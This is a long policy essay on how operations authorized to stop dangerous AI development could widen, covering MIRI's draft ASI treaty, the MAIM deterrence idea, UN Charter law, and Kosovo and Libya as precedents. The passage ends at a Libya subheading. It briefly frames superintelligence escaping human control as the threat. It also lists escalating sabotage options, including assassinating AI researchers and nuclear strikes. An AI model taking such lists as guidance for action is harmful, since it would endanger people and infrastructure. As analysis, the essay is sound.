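# Preventing mission creep when force is authorized to stop dangerous AI development

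## Proposals to use force against AI facilities, and the law they would meet

Mission creep is the expansion of a military operation's aims or means beyond what its planners announced or its authorizers permitted. The phrase dates from 1993, when the Washington Post columnist Jim Hoagland applied it to the UN operation in Somalia, which had gone from guarding food deliveries to fighting a militia.

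No state has yet attacked a facility under international authority because of the AI being built there. Companies train advanced AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of specialized chips in buildings called data centers. Data centers have fixed locations and use a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide and easy to damage. Several writers have concluded that governments should be ready to attack one if the alternative is bad enough. Most of them worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, which some researchers expect to escape human control and kill everyone. Others worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, and about which country gets it first.

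A mandate is a permission to use force that states its purpose, permitted means and limits. No mandate to attack AI facilities exists. If one were ever granted, the states holding it might attack much more than the facilities, or might have wanted it all along for some other war.

### Force to keep anyone from building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea of using force against AI facilities to a general audience in March 2023. A group of researchers and executives had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the ban built a large cluster of chips, other states should be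 willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a broken ban. He also told governments not to frame any of this as a conflict between national interests.

Two and a half years later MIRI put the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward ASI, possibly for decades. It bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic) and requires approval for runs above 10^22. The ban would immediately rule out runs the size of the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips,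 which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit would make a banned run slow, since an H100 does very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second and 16 of them would need around two years to reach 10^24.

The case for backing such limits with force rests on how much could be lost. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and note that no regulator of nuclear plants would tolerate a risk close to that. They also think an ASI ban must succeed completely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea getting the bomb, but a single ASI, built by anyone anywhere, would defeat the purpose of an ASI treaty. So the draft agreement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those fail, lets states "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by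 other means. The most forceful of these, which the draft calls Protective Actions, include sabotage, seizure and military attack.

The argument for a strike depends on how large the risk from ASI is and how likely the strike is to start a great-power war. Someone who puts the first risk at one in ten and the second at one in a thousand will find the argument easy to accept. A lower estimate of the first or a higher estimate of the second makes it much harder to accept, and nobody has a good way of measuring either risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their training limits are guesses that need further study.

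A companion essay, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), likens the enforcing states to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany. It argues that deterrence will fail because some powerful actors believe they can win the race to ASI and profit from it, so states that want to survive have to defeat such projects, including those of superpowers and large corporations. The comparison explains why rivals might cooperate, but the Allies of the Second World War also demanded unconditional surrender, occupied Germany and Japan, and replaced both governments. MIRI asks for none of this and describes the alliance as temporary. Still, a coalition that thinks of itself as the Allies has a precedent for going beyond the destruction of the enemy's factories.

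### Force to keep a rival from building it first

*Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a government that sees a rival about to gain a permanent military advantage through AI will sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with strikes on data centers. It reasons that each side knows this, so each has a reason not to bid for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It presents MAIM both as a description of where the great powers already stand and as a situation worth preserving.

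The argument depends on three steps, and Delaney estimates the probability of each in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be swapped. First, China has to expect that American ASI would leave it nearly powerless (about 70 percent). Second, China has to act on that expectation strongly enough to set American development back by six months or more (60 percent). Third, the United States has to back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a one in four chance that the dynamic slows AI development in this way. The other three quarters include futures in which nobody sabotages anything and futures in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

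Delaney lists the possible attacks in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
- deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
- nuclear strikes, either on AI infrastructure directly or high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent

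Only the top of that list is about data centers alone. Halfway down, the targets are people and the electricity supply.

In the MAIM scenario, a government might bomb data centers to avoid being overthrown. Delaney's main reason for expecting China to act is that the United States has at times pursued regime change, the removal of another country's government by outside force, and with ASI could do so to China. American promises would help only a little, because no earlier promise could bind a country that no longer had any equal.

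The newest proposal concerns US strikes on China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is about what the United States should do if China comes close to AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, recommends among other things that Washington rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including the timing and the means. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on physical infiltration and cyberattacks, and as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but says bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries have never crossed. At an online event a week after publication,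 Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

That is a proposal to prepare, well short of a call to bomb China. Parts of the same report also weaken the case for bombing. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to convert it into wealth and power at reasonable cost. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. It also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, leaving no clear moment to strike.

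Defense specialists have also criticized the idea. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, called discussion of bombing data centers irresponsible but said it was "taking hold in capitals around the world". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centers because of how they might one day be used would be "the height of recklessness".

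### The same strike serves both purposes

The two stated purposes are very different. Yudkowsky and MIRI want nobody to have ASI. The rivalry argument is about who has the most powerful AI. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, which conflicts with keeping the technology out of the world.

A missile strike that destroys a training cluster to protect humanity also improves the competitive position of the attacker's own laboratories, and an observer cannot tell from the strike which result the attacker cared about. Most governments would probably care about both. Such mixed motives are ordinary, but a mandate permits only some of a state's purposes. CNAS lists loss of control over AI as one of five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, alongside military power and economic growth.

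The best outward sign of the attackers' purpose is probably what they do with their own AI. A coalition that has already shut down its own large training runs has made a sacrifice for its stated aim. Delaney argues similarly about MAIM that China would invite escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but that if it were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

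But even the draft agreement does not fully pass this test. It stops new training above the limit but leaves existing models in use, and its first article lets only parties own or operate chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. A country outside the agreement would see a group that keeps the best AI, denies everyone else the hardware and reserves a right to attack. Scher and colleagues would answer that any country can join and that the United States gives up its technological lead under the plan. Both points are true, but countries outside still have grounds for suspicion, and member governments still have a selfish reason to find violations among their competitors.

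### What the UN Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, which binds nearly every state, forbids members to threaten or attack another state's territory or political independence. Bombing a data center on foreign soil without consent is a use of force on any ordinary reading. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Many governments treat a cyberattack as force when it does the kind of damage a bomb would do, so code that wrecks a cooling system probably counts. Code that quietly spoils a training run may not, though it may still break the separate rule against interfering in another state's affairs.

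Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use, which is a particular problem for MAIM. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is also unlawful. A government that publicly promised to bomb its rivals' data centers would therefore need the same legal justification as one that had already bombed them.

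The UN Security Council can provide legal justification for using force. Under Article 42, once the Council has found a threat to the peace and judged that sanctions and other peaceful measures have failed or would fail, it may take action by air, sea or land. The Council has no army, so in practice it passes a resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter that lets willing states act, as it did against Iraq in 1990. Article 42 does not require an imminent attack, so the Council could authorize force against a danger that is years away. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace. Given that precedent, it could make the same finding about ASI if it had the votes.

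A Security Council resolution authorizing force needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. This rule legally separates the two purposes. An American strike to stop China from reaching AGI first could never get Council authorization, and neither could a Chinese strike on the United States. A strike on a third country conceivably could, if Washington and Beijing had both accepted a halt and none of the other three permanent members vetoed it. The Council could therefore authorize force mainly against states that no permanent member wants to protect.

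The other justification is self-defense. Article 51 preserves the right of states to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed. They must report what they do to the Council at once, and their force must be necessary and proportionate to the attack.

Lawyers have argued for decades about how long a state must wait before using force in self-defense. Pre-emptive force is used against an imminent attack, and preventive force against a danger that is not yet imminent. Nearly all the proposals above are preventive. The classic standard for acting early comes from the Caroline affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant,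 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Many states accept some version of that standard for imminent attacks, others read Article 51 literally, and the International Court of Justice has avoided ruling on the question.

Preventive force has much less support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would act against emerging threats even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. A high-level panel appointed by the UN secretary-general replied in 2004 that a state with good evidence of a distant danger should take it to the Council. The following year, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let a state use force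 to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's strict terms.

A government that wanted to strike an AI facility would most likely argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to stop it has come. American and British officials have defended a similar view for attacks on terrorists. The argument has some force for ASI, because if superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody could defend themselves afterward. But the government would have to show that the last chance had come. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is why they set their limit low. That caution is sensible in a treaty, but it means that crossing the limit would be weak evidence of an imminent threat. There is also no attacker in the usual sense, since the people in the facility do not intend to harm anyone. The argument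 is weaker still if the purpose is to hold back a rival. States have never accepted that a competitor's growing strength amounts to an armed attack, and if they did, almost any arms race would justify a war.

A treaty can authorize force against its own members only up to a point. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, but lawyers dispute whether it can do so irrevocably, years in advance. Article 103 of the Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. A treaty cannot authorize force against a state that never joined, because treaties bind only those who consent to them. This limit matters a lot for the draft agreement, whose nonproliferation efforts, Scher and colleagues say, focus mainly on states outside it. The countries most likely to face a Protective Action would not have consented to it, so the coalition would have to rely on Article 42 or 51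 to use force against them.

### How a limited operation widens

A hypothetical case illustrates what could go wrong after a coalition gets permission to use force. A country is training AI above an agreed limit at two sites. One site holds 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, which would cost around $3 billion at 2025 prices, and training on them could pass the draft agreement's limit in about three hours. Diplomacy and sanctions fail, and a coalition receives authorization to disable the two sites and nothing else in the country.

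The most familiar form of mission creep is drift, in which the coalition's aims expand after the operation starts without anyone having planned it. Suppose the bombs hit both buildings, but half the chips had left on trucks the week before. Because the purpose was to stop the training, the warehouse where the chips went looks like a fair target, and then so does its power line. Delaney notes that a determined country could move its work into hardened underground data centers or spread it across many places. Knowledge also survives bombing. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, a number small enough that some officer will eventually propose a list of people to target. If the country keeps rebuilding, someone will say that the real obstacle is its government. Drift is hard for people inside the coalition to argue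 against because each step follows from the original purpose.

With AI, a mandate can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a mandate against training "dangerous" AI that covered facilities with at least 100,000 chips this year would cover those with about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after. More buildings would fall under it each year, even though its wording stayed the same. The draft agreement tries to prevent this by also banning the algorithmic research, but the country in the example is assumed not to be cooperating.

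A pretext differs from mission creep because the wider aim exists from the start and the stated purpose hides it. One member of the coalition might have wanted the country's government gone for twenty years and see the illegal training run, which may be real, as its best opportunity. For the first few days, the operation would look the same as an honest one, with the same aircraft striking the same two sites. The evidence would be in plans written before anyone found the chips, or in continued bombing after the country offered to hand them over. Limits on how an operation may grow do little to restrain a government that already intended a larger war when it sought authorization for a smaller one.

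The third possibility is escalation through retaliation, which can happen even if the coalition has no hidden aim and its stated aim never changes. The attacked country might fire at the coalition's air bases, or at data centers in allied states, as Iran did in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The coalition's members can then claim self-defense under Article 51, and the mandate's limits do not apply to that claim. Within a week they may be fighting a general war that no one authorized but that each of them can defend in law. The attacked country had no right to answer with force if the Council authorized the first strike, but it was arguably acting in self-defense if nobody did.

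Delaney warns that retaliation could be fiercer than the attackers expect, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack on it may look like the start of something larger. Starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage leaves time to negotiate de-escalation. Delaney also suggests building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on one kills fewer people and is easier to recognize as limited. Neither measure helps much if the government under attack believes the coalition will overthrow it whatever it does, because it then has no reason to hold back. Even a coalition with honest and narrow aims can therefore end up in a wide war if its target does not believe it.

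## Kosovo 1999: how the target list grew without a UN mandate

For 78 days in the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its president, Slobodan Milošević, from attacking the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo. The allied governments expected to finish in a few days. As the campaign continued, its means grew far more than its aims. By the end, the allies had cut off electricity to most of Serbia, but they had not invaded and had never demanded that Milošević leave office.

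Kosovo was a province of Serbia, and about 90 percent of its people were Albanian. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had taken away its autonomy in 1989. By 1998 his forces were fighting a guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, and driving civilians from their homes. That September the Security Council invoked Chapter VII in Resolution 1199 and demanded a ceasefire, but it did not authorize force. Washington never asked for a resolution that did, because Russia and China had promised to veto it. Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later gave Congress legal grounds for NATO's air war that included Resolution 1199, the danger to neighboring countries and the threat of a humanitarian catastrophe. None of these amounts to Security Council authorization, and an independent commission called the war illegal but legitimate.

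NATO had no UN mandate and used its own procedure instead. The North Atlantic Council made the decisions, and the ambassadors of all 19 member states had to agree.

### A plan for a few days

On the first night, 24 March, President Clinton announced three goals: to show that NATO was serious about opposing aggression, to deter Milošević from further attacks on civilians and, if necessary, to damage Serbia's ability to wage war in Kosovo. Clinton added that he did not intend to send troops there to fight.

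The plan had three phases of bombing. Phase 1 covered air defenses and command posts across Yugoslavia. Phase 2 added military targets in Kosovo and elsewhere south of the 44th parallel, a line well below Belgrade. Phase 3 extended the bombing to important military and security targets throughout Yugoslavia. NATO's council had approved the plan in principle in October 1998, and in January 1999 it let the secretary general, Javier Solana, decide when to start Phase 1. Each later phase needed another decision.

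Few people expected the campaign to go as far as it did. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work*, the initial plan was for a few days of strikes on about 50 preapproved targets. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told a television interviewer on the first night that she did not see it as a long-term operation. Cohen and Shelton write that they had repeatedly warned the allies not to start unless they were willing to escalate. They had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but General Klaus Naumann, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, had also said beforehand that the campaign could be long.

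Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study by the RAND research institute for the US Air Force, blames the optimism on a misreading of Bosnia, where a short NATO bombing campaign in 1995 had led to a peace agreement. But the Bosnian Serbs were losing on the ground at the time, and Milošević cared much more about Kosovo than about Bosnia. He responded to the bombing by speeding up the expulsions, and Serbian forces eventually drove most of Kosovo's 1.8 million Albanians from their homes. The director of the CIA had predicted something like this weeks earlier, but NATO had not prepared for it. By the second week US officials admitted that the bombing had not stopped the violence, and the goal became getting Serbian forces out and the refugees home.

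### How NATO approved a target

Most targets began as files at a base in England, where American analysts collected satellite and drone pictures. Planners in Belgium and Germany then judged each target's military value and the likely harm to civilians, and lawyers checked it against the laws of war. A review board sent the target to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who passed it to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander. Clark looked at every target himself. Politicians kept the final say over the most sensitive ones, which Cohen and Shelton list as targets in downtown Belgrade or Montenegro (Yugoslavia's smaller republic) and any strike likely to cause high collateral damage.

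According to Lambeth, all 19 NATO governments had to agree to each new phase of the air campaign and later to new categories of target, but only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual targets. They reviewed only those that were politically significant or close to civilians, though France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro.

Other members could still block strikes. The Dutch government refused to approve the bombing of Milošević's presidential palace because it contained a painting by Rembrandt. NATO's ambassadors would not approve strikes on occupied barracks because they feared killing too many conscripts. Clark sometimes had to telephone Solana at the last minute to plead for approval of a single target.

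The United States ran its stealth bombers and cruise missiles through its own chain of command and withheld the details of hundreds of missions from its allies. Nobody outside that chain reviewed the targets unless they were politically significant or close to civilians. Even when targets were reviewed, factual mistakes could get through. On 7 May an American stealth bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Cohen and Shelton explain that the planners meant to hit a military procurement office, that none of their databases had the embassy in the right place, and that nobody noticed the error at any stage of the review.

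### From barracks to power stations

NATO moved to Phase 2 on 27 March, after its ambassadors argued for more than eight hours. Greece and Italy had been calling for an Easter pause in the bombing. Two days later Clark asked to hit the defense and interior ministries in Belgrade, and NATO's political leaders told him it was premature.

Phase 3, the plan's largest geographical expansion, was supposed to begin only after a formal decision by the Council, but the Council never formally voted to start it. It agreed to classes of target within the phase, and Lambeth dates its de facto approval to 30 March. Within days NATO was bombing bridges over the Danube at Novi Sad, north of Belgrade.

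NATO then added oil refineries to its targets. In mid-April political leaders were still refusing Clark permission to attack state television, but on 21 April cruise missiles hit a Belgrade tower that housed the offices of Milošević's party and several television channels. In the early hours of 23 April, NATO bombed the headquarters of the state broadcaster, Radio Television of Serbia (RTS), killing 16 people. A committee of the war crimes tribunal later examined the strike. NATO's leaders met in Washington later that day for the alliance's 50th anniversary. Cohen and Shelton report that the leaders widened the target set there to include military industry and media that spread propaganda. The leaders therefore endorsed attacks on media after NATO had already begun them.

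NATO took longer to approve attacks on the electricity grid because President Jacques Chirac of France opposed any attack that would disable Belgrade's power for long. American and French officers compromised on a bomb that scatters graphite threads over power lines and shorts them out. On 3 May these bombs cut the power to 70 percent of the country, but workers had the equipment running again within 15 hours. Three weeks later NATO attacked the grid again over three nights and damaged it severely. About 80 percent of Serbia lost power, and millions of people had no electricity or running water. Lambeth does not explain how the French objection was overcome. The earlier compromise probably made the objection harder to sustain, since France had already accepted the grid as a target and could now object only to the kind of bomb.

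NATO's master list of possible targets grew from 169 to more than 976. Lambeth warns that far fewer were approved, and the US Air Force's final database shows attacks on 421 fixed targets. Allied aircraft flew 38,004 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), of which 10,484 were strikes. Daily combat and support flights rose from around 200 to more than 1,000.

The restrictions helped create the pressure for more targets. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of strikes were on fixed targets that NATO had already hit, partly because the Serbs repaired things quickly but mainly because there was so little else on the approved list. Aircrews complained about bombing rubble. Meanwhile, the Serbian units doing the killing in Kosovo had scattered and hidden, which they could do safely because NATO had ruled out a ground attack. General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign,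 wanted to leave them alone and bomb Belgrade. Clark insisted on hunting them, with little success, and infrastructure strikes increased anyway as the weeks passed.

Human Rights Watch's *New Figures on Civilian Deaths in Kosovo War* (2000) counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. The Irish Times' *500 civilians killed in bombing of Yugoslavia, report says* compared this with the Pentagon's estimate of only 20 to 30 fatal incidents and Yugoslavia's claim of as many as 5,000 deaths. The Human Rights Watch figure deserves the most trust, since its researchers inspected 42 of the sites and had no side in the war. Lambeth accepts a maximum of 500 but attributes the deaths to "errant attacks", which is too kind to NATO. Human Rights Watch traced more than half of the deaths to attacks on targets it considered either illegitimate or questionable, with RTS, heating plants and bridges among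 the questionable ones. Many of these people died because of NATO's choice of targets, and some of those choices were possible only because the list had grown.

### What kept NATO from going further

On 12 April NATO (1999) published the objectives that Milošević had to meet, and on 23 April the Washington summit repeated them as NATO's final terms. He had to stop the violence, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, accept an international military presence there, let the refugees return, and work toward a political settlement based on the earlier peace talks, but he did not have to leave office.

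Critics at the time thought the aims were shifting. The Heritage Foundation's *Catalogue of Confusion* collected dated quotations from US officials and listed the expulsion of Serbian forces as the third separate war aim. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* review found that US and European objectives stayed largely consistent, with some evolution. The review seems closer to the truth, because US officials had presented the allies with much the same five points just before the bombing began. But the public heard a more modest version first, and the announced aim did change from deterring attacks to reversing them.

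Some of the later targets look like an attack on the government itself. NATO officials talked about four pillars of Milošević's power (the political machine, the media, the security forces and the economy), and NATO bombed party offices, one of his villas and businesses belonging to his family and friends. But he could still end the bombing and stay in office by accepting the five conditions, even after the war crimes tribunal indicted him in late May.

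Alliance consensus best explains why the conditions never grew. A new war aim would have needed explicit agreement from all 19 governments, including the Greek and Italian ones that wanted a pause in the bombing. But consensus also made the campaign hard to stop. Cohen and Shelton list NATO's credibility as one of the three primary interests at stake, and after the Washington summit Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, summed up the leaders' position as "Whatever it takes, we will not lose". Once the alliance was fighting partly for its own reputation, a member that blocked a new category of target risked being blamed for a defeat.

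Fear of casualties also restrained the bombing in some ways and pushed it toward cities in others. It kept ground troops out and, for most of the war, kept most aircraft above 15,000 feet, which helped NATO avoid any combat deaths. But this made the Serbian army hard to find, so the bombing shifted toward fixed targets in cities. After several daylight strikes on bridges killed civilians, US commanders restricted attacks to the evening and night. In May they stopped using cluster bombs, though British forces continued to use them.

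The ban on ground troops might not have lasted another few months. In April Clark had a small team of officers study invasion routes. They preferred going through Hungary and Croatia into northern Serbia, which would have threatened the government directly. On 27 May the defense ministers of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy met secretly in Bonn for over six hours to discuss what an invasion would require. Britain, the keenest to invade, had begun planning to call up reserves and book ferries. Milošević accepted NATO's terms a week after the meeting.

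Russia helped end the war. On 2 June its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and President Martti Ahtisaari of Finland brought Milošević a plan that the United States, Russia and the European Union had already agreed. Cohen and Shelton say nobody can be certain why he accepted, but they think it mattered that he could no longer expect help from Moscow. Russia would very probably not have delivered a demand for his removal, so NATO had good reason to keep its conditions few once it needed Russian help. Moscow also obtained some concessions. Yugoslavia kept formal sovereignty over Kosovo, and the Security Council put the province under international administration in Resolution 1244 on 10 June. But Russia's influence came mostly at the end and did little to slow the growth of the target list in April and May.

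### Was the peace offer a pretext?

Some critics think NATO wanted a war from the start. In February 1999 the United States, Russia and four European powers called Serbia and the Kosovo Albanians to peace talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The talks moved to Paris in March, where the Albanians signed the proposed agreement and Serbia refused. *Reconsidering Rambouillet* names Noam Chomsky, John Pilger and Henry Kissinger among those who believe the talks were designed to fail. Kissinger called the proposed agreement "a provocation, and an excuse to start bombing".

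The critics' main evidence is Appendix B. Paragraph 8, reproduced in *Rambouillet Accord Part 8*, would have given NATO personnel "free and unrestricted passage and unimpeded access throughout the FRY", meaning all of Yugoslavia and not only Kosovo. Another paragraph would have made them immune from arrest. According to testimony at the ICTY (the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia), the draft of 6 February had four parts, covering the framework, the constitution, elections and an ombudsman. The military terms seem to have been added later, which critics see as a sign that somebody wanted Yugoslavia to refuse.

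In a written answer to the British Parliament (Hansard 1999), the minister Baroness Symons confirmed that the published extracts of the text were accurate but said they had been taken out of context, and called the commentary around them Yugoslav propaganda. Asked about it by the Institute for Public Accuracy for *Did Allies Demand Right to Occupy All of Yugoslavia?*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, replied that there had been no intention of occupying Yugoslavia itself. Paragraph 8 also closely follows the wording of the 1995 agreement for NATO troops in Bosnia, so the drafters may have reused a standard form. Serbia said it refused because it would not consider any foreign troops in Kosovo, which suggests that deleting the paragraph would not have won its signature.

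The June settlement is better evidence than any of these statements. It gave the NATO-led force free movement in Kosovo but not in the rest of Yugoslavia. NATO was in a much stronger position in June than in March, so it would have been strange to give up access to the whole country then if that had been the real goal. But the settlement also shows that NATO never needed the access clause and could have dropped it before the war. In *The Conflict over Kosovo*, another RAND study, Stephen Hosmer concludes that some of the Rambouillet terms would have been unacceptable to the Serbian public and that Milošević thought he could hold out for better ones. It is probably fair to say that NATO governments had no hidden plan to occupy Yugoslavia, but that by March they were not trying very hard to write an agreement Serbia could sign.

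A coalition worried about AI could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it asks to inspect two data centers, and its lawyers add a clause that lets inspectors travel anywhere and makes them immune from arrest. Many governments would refuse even if they had nothing to hide, and the refusal would then look like grounds for an attack.

### The two data centers under NATO's rules

The coalition in the earlier example would probably begin well under NATO's procedure, with a short target list that every member had approved. After the trucks leave with half the chips, the members argue for several days about adding the warehouse, and by the time they agree, the chips have been moved again. Aircraft keep returning to the two wrecked buildings because no other targets are approved. The commander asks for more, and each government that refuses has to explain why it is letting the operation fail.

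NATO responded to this kind of frustration by changing the aim of the bombing from stopping Serbian forces directly, which had failed, to hurting Serbia until Milošević gave in. The new aim allowed many more targets, since bombing almost anything a country values will hurt it. The AI coalition could reach the power grid faster than NATO did. NATO took two months to move from air defenses to a serious attack on the electricity supply, but a data center cannot run without power, so a planner could list the nearest substation as part of the target on the first night.

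Unanimity would slow the growth of a target list, but its effect depends on what the rule covers. NATO required it for phases and categories, and a category such as "media" or "electric power" covers many buildings. A stricter coalition would require every member to approve each site outside the original two, including sites assigned to aircraft under national command. A published list of conditions would also help if it were short and the target government could meet it without giving up power. Milošević stayed in office for 16 months after the bombing stopped, until Serbian voters and protesters forced him out in October 2000.

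## Libya 2011: from protecting civilians to the fall of the government

On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, an authorization NATO had lacked in Kosovo. By late October Libyan rebels, backed by NATO aircraft, had overthrown the government of Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, and killed him, though the Council never voted on whether to remove him from power.

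The uprising began in mid-February, while protests were spreading across the Arab world. Gaddafi's opponents soon held Benghazi, the country's second-largest city, and much of the east. On 26 February the Council passed Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo and sanctions and referred the violence to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's forces then retook several towns, and on 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. By 17 March his army was close to Benghazi, and he announced that his troops were coming that night and would show no mercy.

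### The text of Resolution 1973

Resolution 1973 has 29 numbered paragraphs, many of them about sanctions. The broadest permission to use force is one sentence in paragraph 4, which the United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) prints in full. Member states that had notified the Secretary-General could use "all necessary measures" to defend both civilians and "civilian populated areas under threat of attack", including Benghazi. "All necessary measures" is the Council's usual wording for military force. The sentence does not list targets or weapons or set an end date.

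The words "under threat of attack" let states act before anyone had fired on a town. That made sense when tanks were on the road to Benghazi, since waiting for the attack would have left civilians there unprotected. But the Council did not say how close a threat had to be or how anyone would know it had passed.

The same sentence allowed foreign states to act "notwithstanding" the arms embargo in Resolution 1970, wording that mattered a lot once governments wanted to arm the rebels. The sentence also barred "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". Lebanon's ambassador, Nawaf Salam, assured the Council that nobody would occupy "even an inch" of the country.

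Paragraphs 6 to 8 set up the no-fly zone, banning all flights in Libyan airspace except humanitarian ones, flights by the enforcing states, and any others those states judged to be "for the benefit of the Libyan people". The enforcing states could again use all necessary measures to uphold the ban. That authorization alone would have covered shooting down aircraft and probably bombing air defenses, but hardly attacking tanks. Paragraph 4 went much further than the Arab League's request, as Brazil's ambassador pointed out during the meeting.

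The Council also required states using force to tell the Secretary-General immediately what they were doing, and those enforcing the no-fly zone to supply a concept of operations. The Secretary-General had to report to the Council within seven days and then monthly. But nobody outside the coalition could approve or refuse a target. The Council set no end date for the authorization to use force, although it gave its panel of sanctions experts a one-year term.

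### What the abstainers feared

Ten members voted for the resolution, none voted against it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. A Russian or Chinese veto would have stopped it. China's ambassador said Beijing had abstained out of respect for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

The abstainers asked good questions. According to the UN's summary, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that the sponsors had not explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or "what the limits of the engagement would be". China had also asked specific questions and received no answers. India objected to voting with so little clear information and before the UN's envoy had reported. Germany saw a risk of heavy loss of life and a long war that could draw in the region. Brazil doubted that force would end the violence and feared it would do "more harm than good"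 to the civilians it was meant to help.

According to the UN's summary, the resolution's supporters agreed that the aim was "solely to protect civilians". Susan Rice, for the United States, added that Libyans should decide Libya's future. But several speakers also said that Gaddafi's government had lost its legitimacy. The German ambassador, Peter Wittig, was the bluntest. Although he abstained, he told the Council that it intended partly to send Gaddafi and his associates the message "that their time is over".

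Some of the resolution's sponsors already wanted Gaddafi gone before the vote. On 8 March, nine days earlier, President Obama and the British prime minister, David Cameron, agreed on common objectives. *Readout of the President's Call with Prime Minister Cameron* (2011) lists these as an end to the violence, Gaddafi's departure "as quickly as possible", and a political transition. On 10 March France recognized the rebels' National Transitional Council as the representative of the Libyan people. Gaddafi's departure was therefore one of several purposes before the bombing began, although the mandate covered only the protection of civilians. *Winning in Libya* (2013), a study by the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), likewise notes that the resolutions did not direct regime change but many key leaders thought it highly desirable.

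Leaders can want a government to fall without planning to bomb until it does. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, opposed the intervention and recalled Obama describing it as a "51–49" decision, which suggests that Obama had no settled plan to overthrow the Libyan government. The evidence from early March fits mixed motives better than it fits the view that protecting civilians was a pretext.

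### From Benghazi to Sirte

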